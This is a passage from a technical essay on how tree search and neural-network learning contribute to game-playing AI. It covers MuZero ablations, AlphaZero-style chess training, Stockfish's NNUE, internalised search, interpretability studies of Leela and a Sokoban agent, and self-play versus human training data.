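| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
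| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |

Adding search data to search targets raises the median by 21.8 points, and adding search targets to search data raises it by 23.6. The median of the per-task differences is smaller, only about 15 points for the first and 12 for the second.

The interaction is small overall but large in Sokoban. There, an agent with search data but one-step targets solved no puzzles, so the search data cannot have helped it. The same data added 18.7 points when the agent also had search targets. The interaction in Sokoban must therefore be at least 18.7 points, ten times the figure from the medians. In Hero and Minipacman, by contrast, agents with search data did better without search targets than with them. Hamrick and colleagues detected no interaction in a statistical test, but they tested for a single interaction shared by all the tasks, so opposite effects in different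 tasks could have cancelled out.

The baseline in the first row still looks one step ahead, so its 46.7 points already include a little search. Its learned model was also trained to predict only one step into the future, while the other versions' models were trained to predict five. Some of the apparent benefit of search may therefore come from a better model. If a five-step model would have raised the baseline to 55 points, the interaction would be 10.1 points.

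Test-time search made a big difference in only two tasks. In 9 × 9 Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but its network alone won only 40% when it had trained with search for both purposes. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a double pendulum and gets no reward until it is nearly upright, test-time search tripled the score. In the other six tasks it added about 12 points at most, so the network had already gained nearly all of the benefit of search during training.

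### How deep the search has to be

Hamrick and colleagues also tested how much of this benefit requires looking far ahead. They kept the number of simulations the same and limited the search tree to one, two, three or five moves, or set no limit. They tested the trained networks without search, so the results are only about search during training. In most tasks the depth made little difference, and two moves were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt performance in Minipacman.

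In a related experiment, the search used the PUCT rule for the first few moves of each simulation and sampled later moves from the policy. Of the tasks tested, only Go benefited from using PUCT deeper in the tree. This matters because a search that uses PUCT only for the first move doesn't need to build a tree, and its simulations are much easier to run in parallel.

The Go result comes from a modest network trained on a small board with 150 simulations per move, so it doesn't establish that AlphaGo Zero could have succeeded with two-move searches on the full board.

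Searching more than usual at test time didn't help much. Most of the agents had trained with 50 simulations or fewer. With 625 at test time, the median score was 4.7 points below normal, possibly because errors in MuZero's learned model build up over long imagined sequences. When the search used the real simulator instead, extra simulations added about 2 points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled in that case, but the simulator contained information that players don't have, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

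Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, where what the network has learned fits less well. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moved them to new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but none of them came close to an agent trained on the new kind of maze. Even with a perfect simulator, search depends on the network's policy and values, which were also unreliable in the new mazes.

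### Braun's chess system

Test-time search helps much more in chess than in most of these tasks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, published in September 2026, describes an AlphaZero-style system that Bertil Braun trained from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight consumer GPUs. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20. The network has 6.32 million weights, and it learned from 3.25 million games and roughly 100 billion simulations.

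Braun tested the finished network at five levels of search against versions of Stockfish 13 that he limited to fixed numbers of positions per move. He took the ratings of these versions from a published calibration, so the numbers below aren't comparable with AlphaGo Zero's.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
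| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search added 1,593 points to the same set of weights, but each tenfold increase in search added less than the one before. Braun tested the weights against two opponents at each search level and used the rating from the closer match. At 100 simulations the two matches gave ratings 128 points apart, so the exact gains are uncertain. The gains still shrink when only the matches against the weaker opponents are used, from 670 points to 495, 245 and 179.

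Some of the shrinkage may come from draws, which become more common as chess programs improve. In the table's matches, the system drew 18 of 100 games at 100 simulations and 56 at 100,000. The larger searches also explored several lines at once, four at 10,000 simulations and 16 at 100,000. This speeds up the search but makes it slightly less effective, because the program chooses each line before it has the results of the others. In a separate test, exploring 16 lines at once lowered playing strength by about 45 Elo at 1,000 simulations, a difference small enough to be chance, and by about 235 Elo at 100 simulations.

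More search can also increase the advantage of a better network. A smaller network that Braun trained to copy a larger one was 176 Elo weaker when both used 25 simulations, and 258 weaker when both used 250. The gap may not keep growing, since a later small network was 417 Elo behind the final system at 10,000 simulations and 378 behind at 100,000.

### Saving search during training

Braun also tried several ways to use less search in training, but most failed because of their effects on the rest of the loop.

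Braun first tried a version of KataGo's playout cap randomisation, with 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The 150-simulation moves took up 43% of the search but provided no direct training targets for the policy. The technique had helped KataGo, but chess games are shorter than Go games and value learning was already going well. Braun found no sign that the extra games made up for the lost policy targets.

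Next, Braun added a network output that predicted how much search each position needed. With about the same total search, the targets came closer to those of a very deep search, but the system learned more slowly and fell 60 to 100 Elo behind. More than a third of the positions got only about 36% of the normal search, and their targets stayed close to what the network already predicted. Braun suggests that accurate targets can still teach the network very little.

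A third method stopped searches early when further simulations seemed unlikely to matter. At its most aggressive setting, it skipped about 14% of the simulations without a measurable loss of strength. But the whole cycle became only 3% faster, because self-play was already running alongside network training and most of the skipped search hadn't been delaying the cycle.

The worst failure came from a reasonable attempt to stop very long endgames from dominating the training data. An earlier version searched late positions less and left them out of the main training targets. The network then often failed to win endgames that it should have won, and around 30% of games reached the length limit. The program labelled those games with the value from a shallow search instead of a real result, and more than a third of the training positions had such a label. These poor labels made endgame play worse,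 which left more games unfinished. Braun restored the full search and changed several other things at about the same time, so he can't tell how much each change helped.

He credits the final strength to the system as a whole for similar reasons. Most of his tests of individual parts used a single run, a short continuation of an earlier run, or a fixed set of stored positions, and none of these measures what a part adds to the finished program. Some choices also change several things at once. For example, starting with a small network and switching to a larger one affects the network's capacity, its training history and the compute needed for each self-play game.

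Better evidence may now be affordable. One run costs $43.20 and takes 2.5 days, so training all 64 combinations of six optional parts would cost about $2,800 and take 160 days on one machine. Repeating the runs would multiply both figures. Even so, few research groups could have considered such an experiment when AlphaZero appeared.

### Stockfish and the value of speed

In the full evaluation that Silver and colleagues published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It won by choosing which positions to examine more selectively and judging each one better. The gap in total computation was smaller than the gap in positions searched, because running a large network on one position takes far more calculation than adding up handcrafted features. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four chips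 designed for neural networks.

Stockfish uses *alpha–beta search*, which skips moves that it can already rule out. Suppose it has found that one move leads to an even position, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a knight for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first. Alpha–beta search works best when positions can be evaluated very quickly, and a network like AlphaZero's would slow it down enormously.

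In August 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network small enough to avoid most of this problem. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" and that the idea came from computer shogi. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so most of the network's input stays the same from one position to the next. The program reuses its earlier calculations and updates only the affected part, which an ordinary processor can do quickly. The first networks learned to predict the evaluations that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. Search therefore produced their training targets, as it does in AlphaZero, but for the value rather than the policy.

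The developers tested the new evaluation against the handcrafted one in 60,000 fast games. It won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo, and it gained 89 in a test with more time and more processor threads. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Copeland reported that the new version examined only about half as many positions a second. The network gained about 90 Elo despite this loss of speed, so its advantage would probably have been larger if both versions had examined the same number of positions.

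This is one of the cleaner comparisons of learned and handcrafted knowledge because the rest of the program stayed nearly the same. The result applies to fast alpha–beta search, where a larger and more accurate network could easily have made Stockfish weaker by slowing it down. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handcrafted evaluation altogether. Stockfish 18 can still examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful machines.

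Stockfish, which uses this combination of fast alpha–beta search and a small learned evaluator, won the main engine championships of 2025 and 2026. The best known is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a 100-game final. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 57.5 to 42.5 in 2025 and a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in 2026. The 2026 win was its twelfth title in a row. Stockfish also won Chess.com's computer championships in both years.

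Leela, which uses AlphaZero's approach of a larger network and a more selective search, won the TCEC final in 2019 and early 2020. Stockfish ended that success before it adopted NNUE, beating Leela by 53.5 to 46.5 in the season before the change and by 54.5 to 45.5 in the season after. NNUE had made Stockfish about 90 Elo stronger against its own older version, but the margin over Leela barely changed, perhaps because Leela was improving too. These matches also compare different hardware, since Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs.

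Stockfish's network learns from Leela's evaluations, so some of its strength comes from the searches Leela carried out during training. The championship results therefore don't show that search matters more than learning.

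## When a network learns to do the work of search

AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays without search, but its rating of 3,055 partly reflects the searches it learned to imitate. Training can store the results of search in a network's weights, so it can be wrong to credit a system's capability to the network or to search alone.

### Internalisation

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give this process a formal definition. Let $h_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $P(h_\theta)$ be a slower procedure that consults the network without changing it, such as a tree search. New weights $\theta'$ *internalise* the procedure if

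$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x,$$

and the new network takes less time than the procedure did. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, weights that gave the search's probabilities in one evaluation, and did the same in every other position, would have internalised the search.

No network can be expected to match a search in every position of chess or Go, so Tsilivis and colleagues also give a looser definition. It requires only that the fast network and the slow procedure have nearly the same average error on some distribution of inputs. The two can still disagree on individual inputs, and their average errors may differ widely on other distributions.

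AlphaGo Zero's training is one example of internalisation. An older one is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree with a search a few moves deeper. In both cases, the old and new weights belong to the same kind of model. This separates internalisation from *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system that may work differently.

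Internalisation can also make a task learnable, as Tsilivis and colleagues prove for *parity*. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden set are 1. If the hidden set is bits 2, 5 and 9, a learner that has found only bits 2 and 5 still guesses no better than chance, so its partial progress doesn't reduce its error. That makes parity very hard for methods like gradient descent, which improve by following small reductions in average error.

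Including intermediate steps in the training data solves the problem. The data first show bit 2, then the parity of bits 2 and 5, and then the parity of all three bits. A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to write out these steps. Training then removes the steps one at a time, starting with the first, so at each stage the network only has to add one more bit to the set it has already found. By the end, it gives the right answer for every possible input without writing out the steps, and the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

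The proof assumes that the network has a built-in function that tells odd from even, and that somebody who knows the hidden set supplies the intermediate answers. AlphaGo Zero had no such teacher and had to compute its targets by search. The parity result still shows how an ablation can mislead. Removing the written steps from the finished network doesn't hurt its performance, because it no longer uses them, but removing them from training would leave it unable to learn the task.

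Internalised skills can also be more fragile. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to keep a running total of up to 25 numbers in clock arithmetic. Networks trained only on final answers failed, while networks that wrote out every step succeeded, even on inputs from a different distribution. When the researchers gradually removed the steps, many networks still answered almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but far fewer did so on unfamiliar ones. In two runs they tracked, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell progressively as they removed more steps. They suspect that the networks learned shortcuts that work mainly on the training distribution.

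### Chess with the search done in advance

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion evaluations covering 530 million positions. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. To play, the network scores every legal move once and picks the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies.

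The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

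"Without search" also has a small exception. The transformer sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions because it rated many moves equally good. When its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the researchers checked these predictions with Stockfish and let it choose among the five.

They also ran a tournament among several programs, with these results:

| Program | How it chooses a move | Elo |
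|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | One network evaluation | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | Evaluates the position after each legal move | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy only | One network evaluation | 2,292 |
| Leela, value only | Evaluates the position after each legal move | 2,418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| 270-million-weight transformer | Scores each legal move | 2,299 |
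| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Searches 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. But without search, Leela's policy is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so about three quarters of what search adds to AlphaZero can also come from a better network. We can't tell from the table what made Leela's network better, because the two programs differ in architecture, data and training.

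The transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that taught it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.09 per game. Its size helped, since smaller versions with 9 million and 136 million weights reached only 2,025 and 2,259. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether even larger networks would close the gap.

Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to produce the labels without running in parallel. In that time it also found a best move in all 530 million positions, to a higher standard than the transformer ever reached. The transformer would therefore have to play more than half a billion moves before it saved any of Stockfish's time, even if running the transformer took no computation. The system still relies on search, but the search happened before the games instead of during them.

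The number of labels mattered as well as their quality. In tests with a 9-million-weight version, a network that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seemed to come from the first network having many more labels, about 29 for each position, judging by a test in which the researchers gave both networks the same amount of data.

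Stockfish's search accounts for only part of the transformer's skill. The labels also depend on Stockfish's evaluation network, and the transformer had to generalise from them to new positions. Training the same transformer on Stockfish evaluations made without search would show how much the search added to the labels.

### ChessFormer

Developers of Leela obtained similar strength by distilling Leela's searches. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a 240-million-weight network called ChessFormer on 500 million self-play games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. Its policy alone reached 2,347 Elo on a scale where the 270-million-weight transformer's rating is set at 2,299. ChessFormer used about a thirtieth as much computation per move as that transformer.

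Most of that reduction in computation comes from how the two networks choose moves. ChessFormer's policy runs once per position, while the other transformer runs once per legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 runs per position. A single run of ChessFormer takes about 60% as much computation as a single run of the other transformer.

Its architecture also suits chess better. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how pairs of squares relate, so it can link a bishop's square closely to the far end of its diagonal. In small networks, learning these relations instead of simply numbering the squares raised the accuracy of the predicted moves from 57.4% to 59.3%, a slightly larger gain than from doubling the network's size.

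*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that rates 2,374 with its policy and 2,466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move. The higher rating is almost the same as AlphaZero's 2,470 with 400 simulations. The ratings come from different tournaments, but both use the same transformer as a fixed reference point. On the published estimates, the new network needs about 150 billion operations per move, while AlphaZero's search needs about 700 billion. A network trained on search results can therefore match an older program's search with about a fifth of the computation during play.

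In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that their networks became about equally strong whether they trained on games played by a convolutional network with search or by another ChessFormer with search. They conclude that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the kind of network it uses. The full Leela engine was over 100 Elo stronger with the new network than with a convolutional network of similar size. Search also benefited from the better network, so stronger play without search didn't make search redundant.

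### Looking inside Leela

A raw network might choose its moves by working through future moves internally or by combining a very large number of learned patterns, and its playing strength doesn't show which. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer trained on an earlier network's searches.

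In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. They tested this with *activation patching*, which replaces some of the numbers that a network computes along the way:

1. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't.
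2. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. The change had to alter Leela's choice a lot and the weaker network's only slightly.
3. They ran Leela's network on both positions and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes for each square in each layer.
4. They ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
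5. They measured how far this reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

A large drop means the network was using information stored at that square in that layer. In the early layers, the square with the changed piece mattered most. In the middle layers, it was the square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example). In the last layers, it was the square where the first move would land.

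In layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues then traced how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One late head often carried information from the follow-up square to the first move's square. Setting the weight for that one pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

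Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When the follow-up was a rook move, for instance, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently used these heads to work out what the piece would do after it moved.

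Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small model trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations. Given the first move, it identified the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

These experiments are good evidence that future moves affect Leela's choice in difficult tactical positions. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where the first move had landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares different lines.

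### Longer lines and forgotten solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method to the player's third and fourth moves. The third move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle, and probes could still read the fourth, though with low accuracy. The same attention head helped at several look-ahead distances, which suggests a reusable mechanism, but its importance varied greatly with the pattern of captures and whether the line ended in checkmate.

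Cruz also studied puzzles with two first moves that are about equally good. Disrupting the square of a follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. A network that compares lines should behave like this, although Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

The network may work out the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final layer chose another. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and 87% involved a sacrifice.

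Look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. The follow-up squares affected the network's output, and a probe could read them with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the late layers gave more weight to safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected 519 wrong answers but made 129 right answers wrong, so favoring safe play was sometimes useful.

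Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them, so the training objective didn't favor the wrong move. Such positions were probably missing from the training games, and a preference for safety that helps in normal games carried over to them. The failure resembles the fragile shortcuts in clock arithmetic, except that here the network computed the right answer and then overrode it. With enough search during play, the full engine recovers the forgotten solutions.

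### Planning in a Sokoban network

Leela's network had search results to copy, but DRC, a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, learned to plan without them. It learned by trial and error from rewards, with no search and no model of the game supplied. DRC is *recurrent*, meaning it applies the same three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in this memory and changed the agent's behaviour by altering them. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. They formed in a way that resembled a search working forwards and backwards at once.

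Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the weights. The memory contains grids the size of the board, and each movement grid stands for one direction. A high number at a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

- It marks the first steps of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
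- Each pass extends the paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Continuing straight is easier than turning.
- A wall or other obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another can take its place.
- If two paths need different moves from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test whether these grids hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the grids had stored from previous steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 grids that seemed unrelated to paths lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path grids lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also used their description of the network to extend its abilities. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve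 a 40 × 40 level.

Ablations of MuZero suggested that training targets produced by search were essential for Sokoban, but DRC, a recurrent network, reached strong play without them. Recurrence may be part of the reason, since repeating the same layers makes it easy to extend a path one step at a time.

### Internal search or a large store of heuristics

A network could pass some of the tests for look-ahead by using heuristics. It might have learned a rule like "sacrifice on g6 if a rook can reach h4", which makes h4 important without any calculation of what follows. Several kinds of evidence together make this explanation less likely:

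| Evidence for search | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Future moves affect the choice | Yes, in selected puzzles | Yes |
| The network compares alternatives | Some evidence, in puzzles with two good moves | Yes, competing paths suppress each other |
| One mechanism works in many situations | Partly, but it varies with the type of puzzle | Yes, and it can extend to a larger board |
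| Extra thinking time helps | Doesn't apply, since one evaluation has 15 layers | Yes, the solve rate rises by 4.7% |

Unfamiliar positions should help separate the two explanations, because heuristics ought to fail when the patterns they rely on are missing. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves, and removed certain kinds of position from its training data. In the new positions, it nearly always made legal moves, but the moves were often worse. It matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time on ordinary test positions. On boards with up to 15 white knights, it moved legally 90% of the time but matched Stockfish only 2% of the time. It was also weaker than programs that search explicitly at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting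 pieces.

A drop like this doesn't rule out internal search, since MuZero's explicit search also did poorly in new mazes. Short forced checkmates are a cleaner test because the rules decide the result, so the network doesn't need to judge the final position. A reliable search would find them however strange the position looked, and would fail only when the line became too long. Leela's network fails some of these tests, as the forgotten checkmates show, but the correct follow-up is often present in its activations. It seems to combine some look-ahead with heuristics that can override it.

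## Self-play games and human games as training data

Chess networks play worse in positions unlike those in their training games, so a program's skill should depend heavily on which games it learns from. AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own training games, which changed as the program improved, unlike a fixed collection of human games.

### How self-play makes a curriculum

In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner because it is the same program or a slightly older version. Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiments showed that such an opponent is better for training than a much weaker or stronger one.

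The positions in self-play games also change as the program improves. Silver and colleagues show games from three stages of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. After 3 hours, the program greedily captured stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory. A game from hour 70 had several battles going at once, and White won it by half a point. A half-point mistake can't decide a game in which both players blunder away whole groups, but once the blunders stop, smaller mistakes start to decide games, and the network can learn about them from the results. Nobody has to plan this sequence. Plaat describes self-play programs as methods that teach themselves which examples to learn from.

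AlphaGo Zero generated self-play games in batches of 25,000 and trained on the latest 500,000, so a game left the training data after about 20 batches. If the program stops playing a certain kind of position, that kind soon disappears from the training data. Earlier researchers had warned that self-play might cause networks to forget skills or cycle without improving, but Silver and colleagues saw no sign of either in AlphaGo Zero's ratings.

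A curriculum like this covers only the positions the program steers towards. The release notes for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describe several months of extra training on small-board games that began from many different positions. The network became much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks, although some of the gain must come from concentrating on one board size.

### What a game has to provide

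Self-play needs rules exact enough for a computer to simulate the game, and a clear result to correct the network. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it rated as clearly lost, which saved computation but slightly weakened this correction. To check those ratings, DeepMind had it play 10% of games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

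Simulation also has to be fast and easy to run in parallel. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing all the games from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run one after another would take about 12 years, so DeepMind must have had roughly 1,500 games running at once. A task that needs physical equipment or human judges couldn't produce results nearly that fast.

### The same network trained on human games

To compare the two kinds of data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The policy target in each position was simply the move that the human had played. The network also learned to predict the winner, but they gave that error only a hundredth of the usual weight, to keep the network from memorising results. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on:

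| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's move predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25. The paper's text states that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but the paper's figures, given here, show the reverse.

The player trained on human games was better at predicting human moves and was stronger at first, but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within 24 hours of training. A network that learns to predict human moves also learns to predict human mistakes, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training targets came from a search that usually played better than the network itself.

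Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but the difference shouldn't be exaggerated. A network trained without any human games still chose the professional's move about half the time. The larger, stronger network, trained for 40 days, matched the professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%.

This comparison holds the architecture fixed, but the training data differ. The human games were fewer and came from weaker players. Each human position had one move as its target, while each self-play position had probabilities for all the moves. The human games also stayed the same throughout training. Training a new network on a fixed set of self-play games would help separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the quality of the games. Silver and colleagues did train such a network for their architecture experiment,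 but they rated it at five seconds a move and the human-trained player at 0.4 seconds, so the two ratings aren't comparable.

### AlphaGo Master

The human-trained network in that comparison learned only by imitating people. AlphaGo Master also started with human games, but then improved through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, so starting from human games doesn't rule out superhuman play.

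Since AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11, it is tempting to conclude that human data had held Master back. But the two programs differed in more than their data:

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | From training on human games | Random |
| Input | Handcrafted features | Stones on the board, recent positions and the colour to move |
| Evaluation in the search | Network and fast random games | Network only |
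| Self-play training | Length not reported | 29 million games over 40 days |

Both programs ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, so hardware doesn't explain the gap, but any of the differences in the table might. The fast random games are a plausible cause, since tuning AlphaGo eventually led DeepMind to drop them. AlphaGo Zero may also have trained for longer.

A clean test of whether human games do harm would repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training from weights trained on human games and change nothing else. Without that test, I think the match shows only that human games are unnecessary for reaching this level in Go.

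### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that professionals play, and later dropped some of them. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often.

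AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the order people do. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but it learned them only much later in training. A self-play program has no teacher to show it a ladder, so it has to come across enough of them in its own games. The convolutional network probably made ladders harder to learn, as Tian and colleagues suspected of ELF OpenGo.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

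In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, followed this process in much more detail for chess. They defined a *concept* as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as the difference in pawns or a score for king safety. Many of their concepts came from the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

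They then used probes to find out when each concept appeared in the network. They took positions from human games, ran them through versions of AlphaZero saved during training, and recorded the activations $z$ after each of the network's 20 blocks. For each concept $c$, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its value from those activations:

$$\hat{c} = w^\top z + b, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (\hat{c}_n - c_n)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|.$$

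The penalty terms push most of the weights $w$ to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the 16,384 activations. A more flexible probe might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the activations. McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on new positions, using a score of 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. As controls, they also fitted probes that used the raw input instead of the activations, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

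Stockfish's overall score was almost impossible to read from the network early in training. After 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth block scored above 0.75. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own value output, using the formula $\hat{v} = \tanh(w^\top c + b)$, where $c$ is now a list of concept scores. The weights changed as follows:

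- Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at about 16,000 steps.
- King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps.
- In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the value of each piece settled near the figures in chess books after about 128,000 steps.

Standard opening moves became common between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Kramnik, who had not seen these results, compared games between successive versions and reached similar conclusions. He concluded that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better. He thought the main improvement from there to 128,000 steps was in evaluating attacks on the king.

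The curriculum plausibly explains this order. In games between nearly random players, having more pieces is probably the best predictor of who will win. King safety helps predict results only once the players can carry out an attack.

The rules of chess did not determine everything AlphaZero learned. McGrath and colleagues compared Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Two runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different standard move. Neither move is clearly better. AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of humans. In recorded games before 1800, players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later players branched out, while AlphaZero started by trying everything and then narrowed its choices.

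The probes show only correlations, so the network might represent something that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. They can also find only concepts that someone has defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and that four top grandmasters studied some of the new concepts from example positions.

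### Beating KataGo with bad Go

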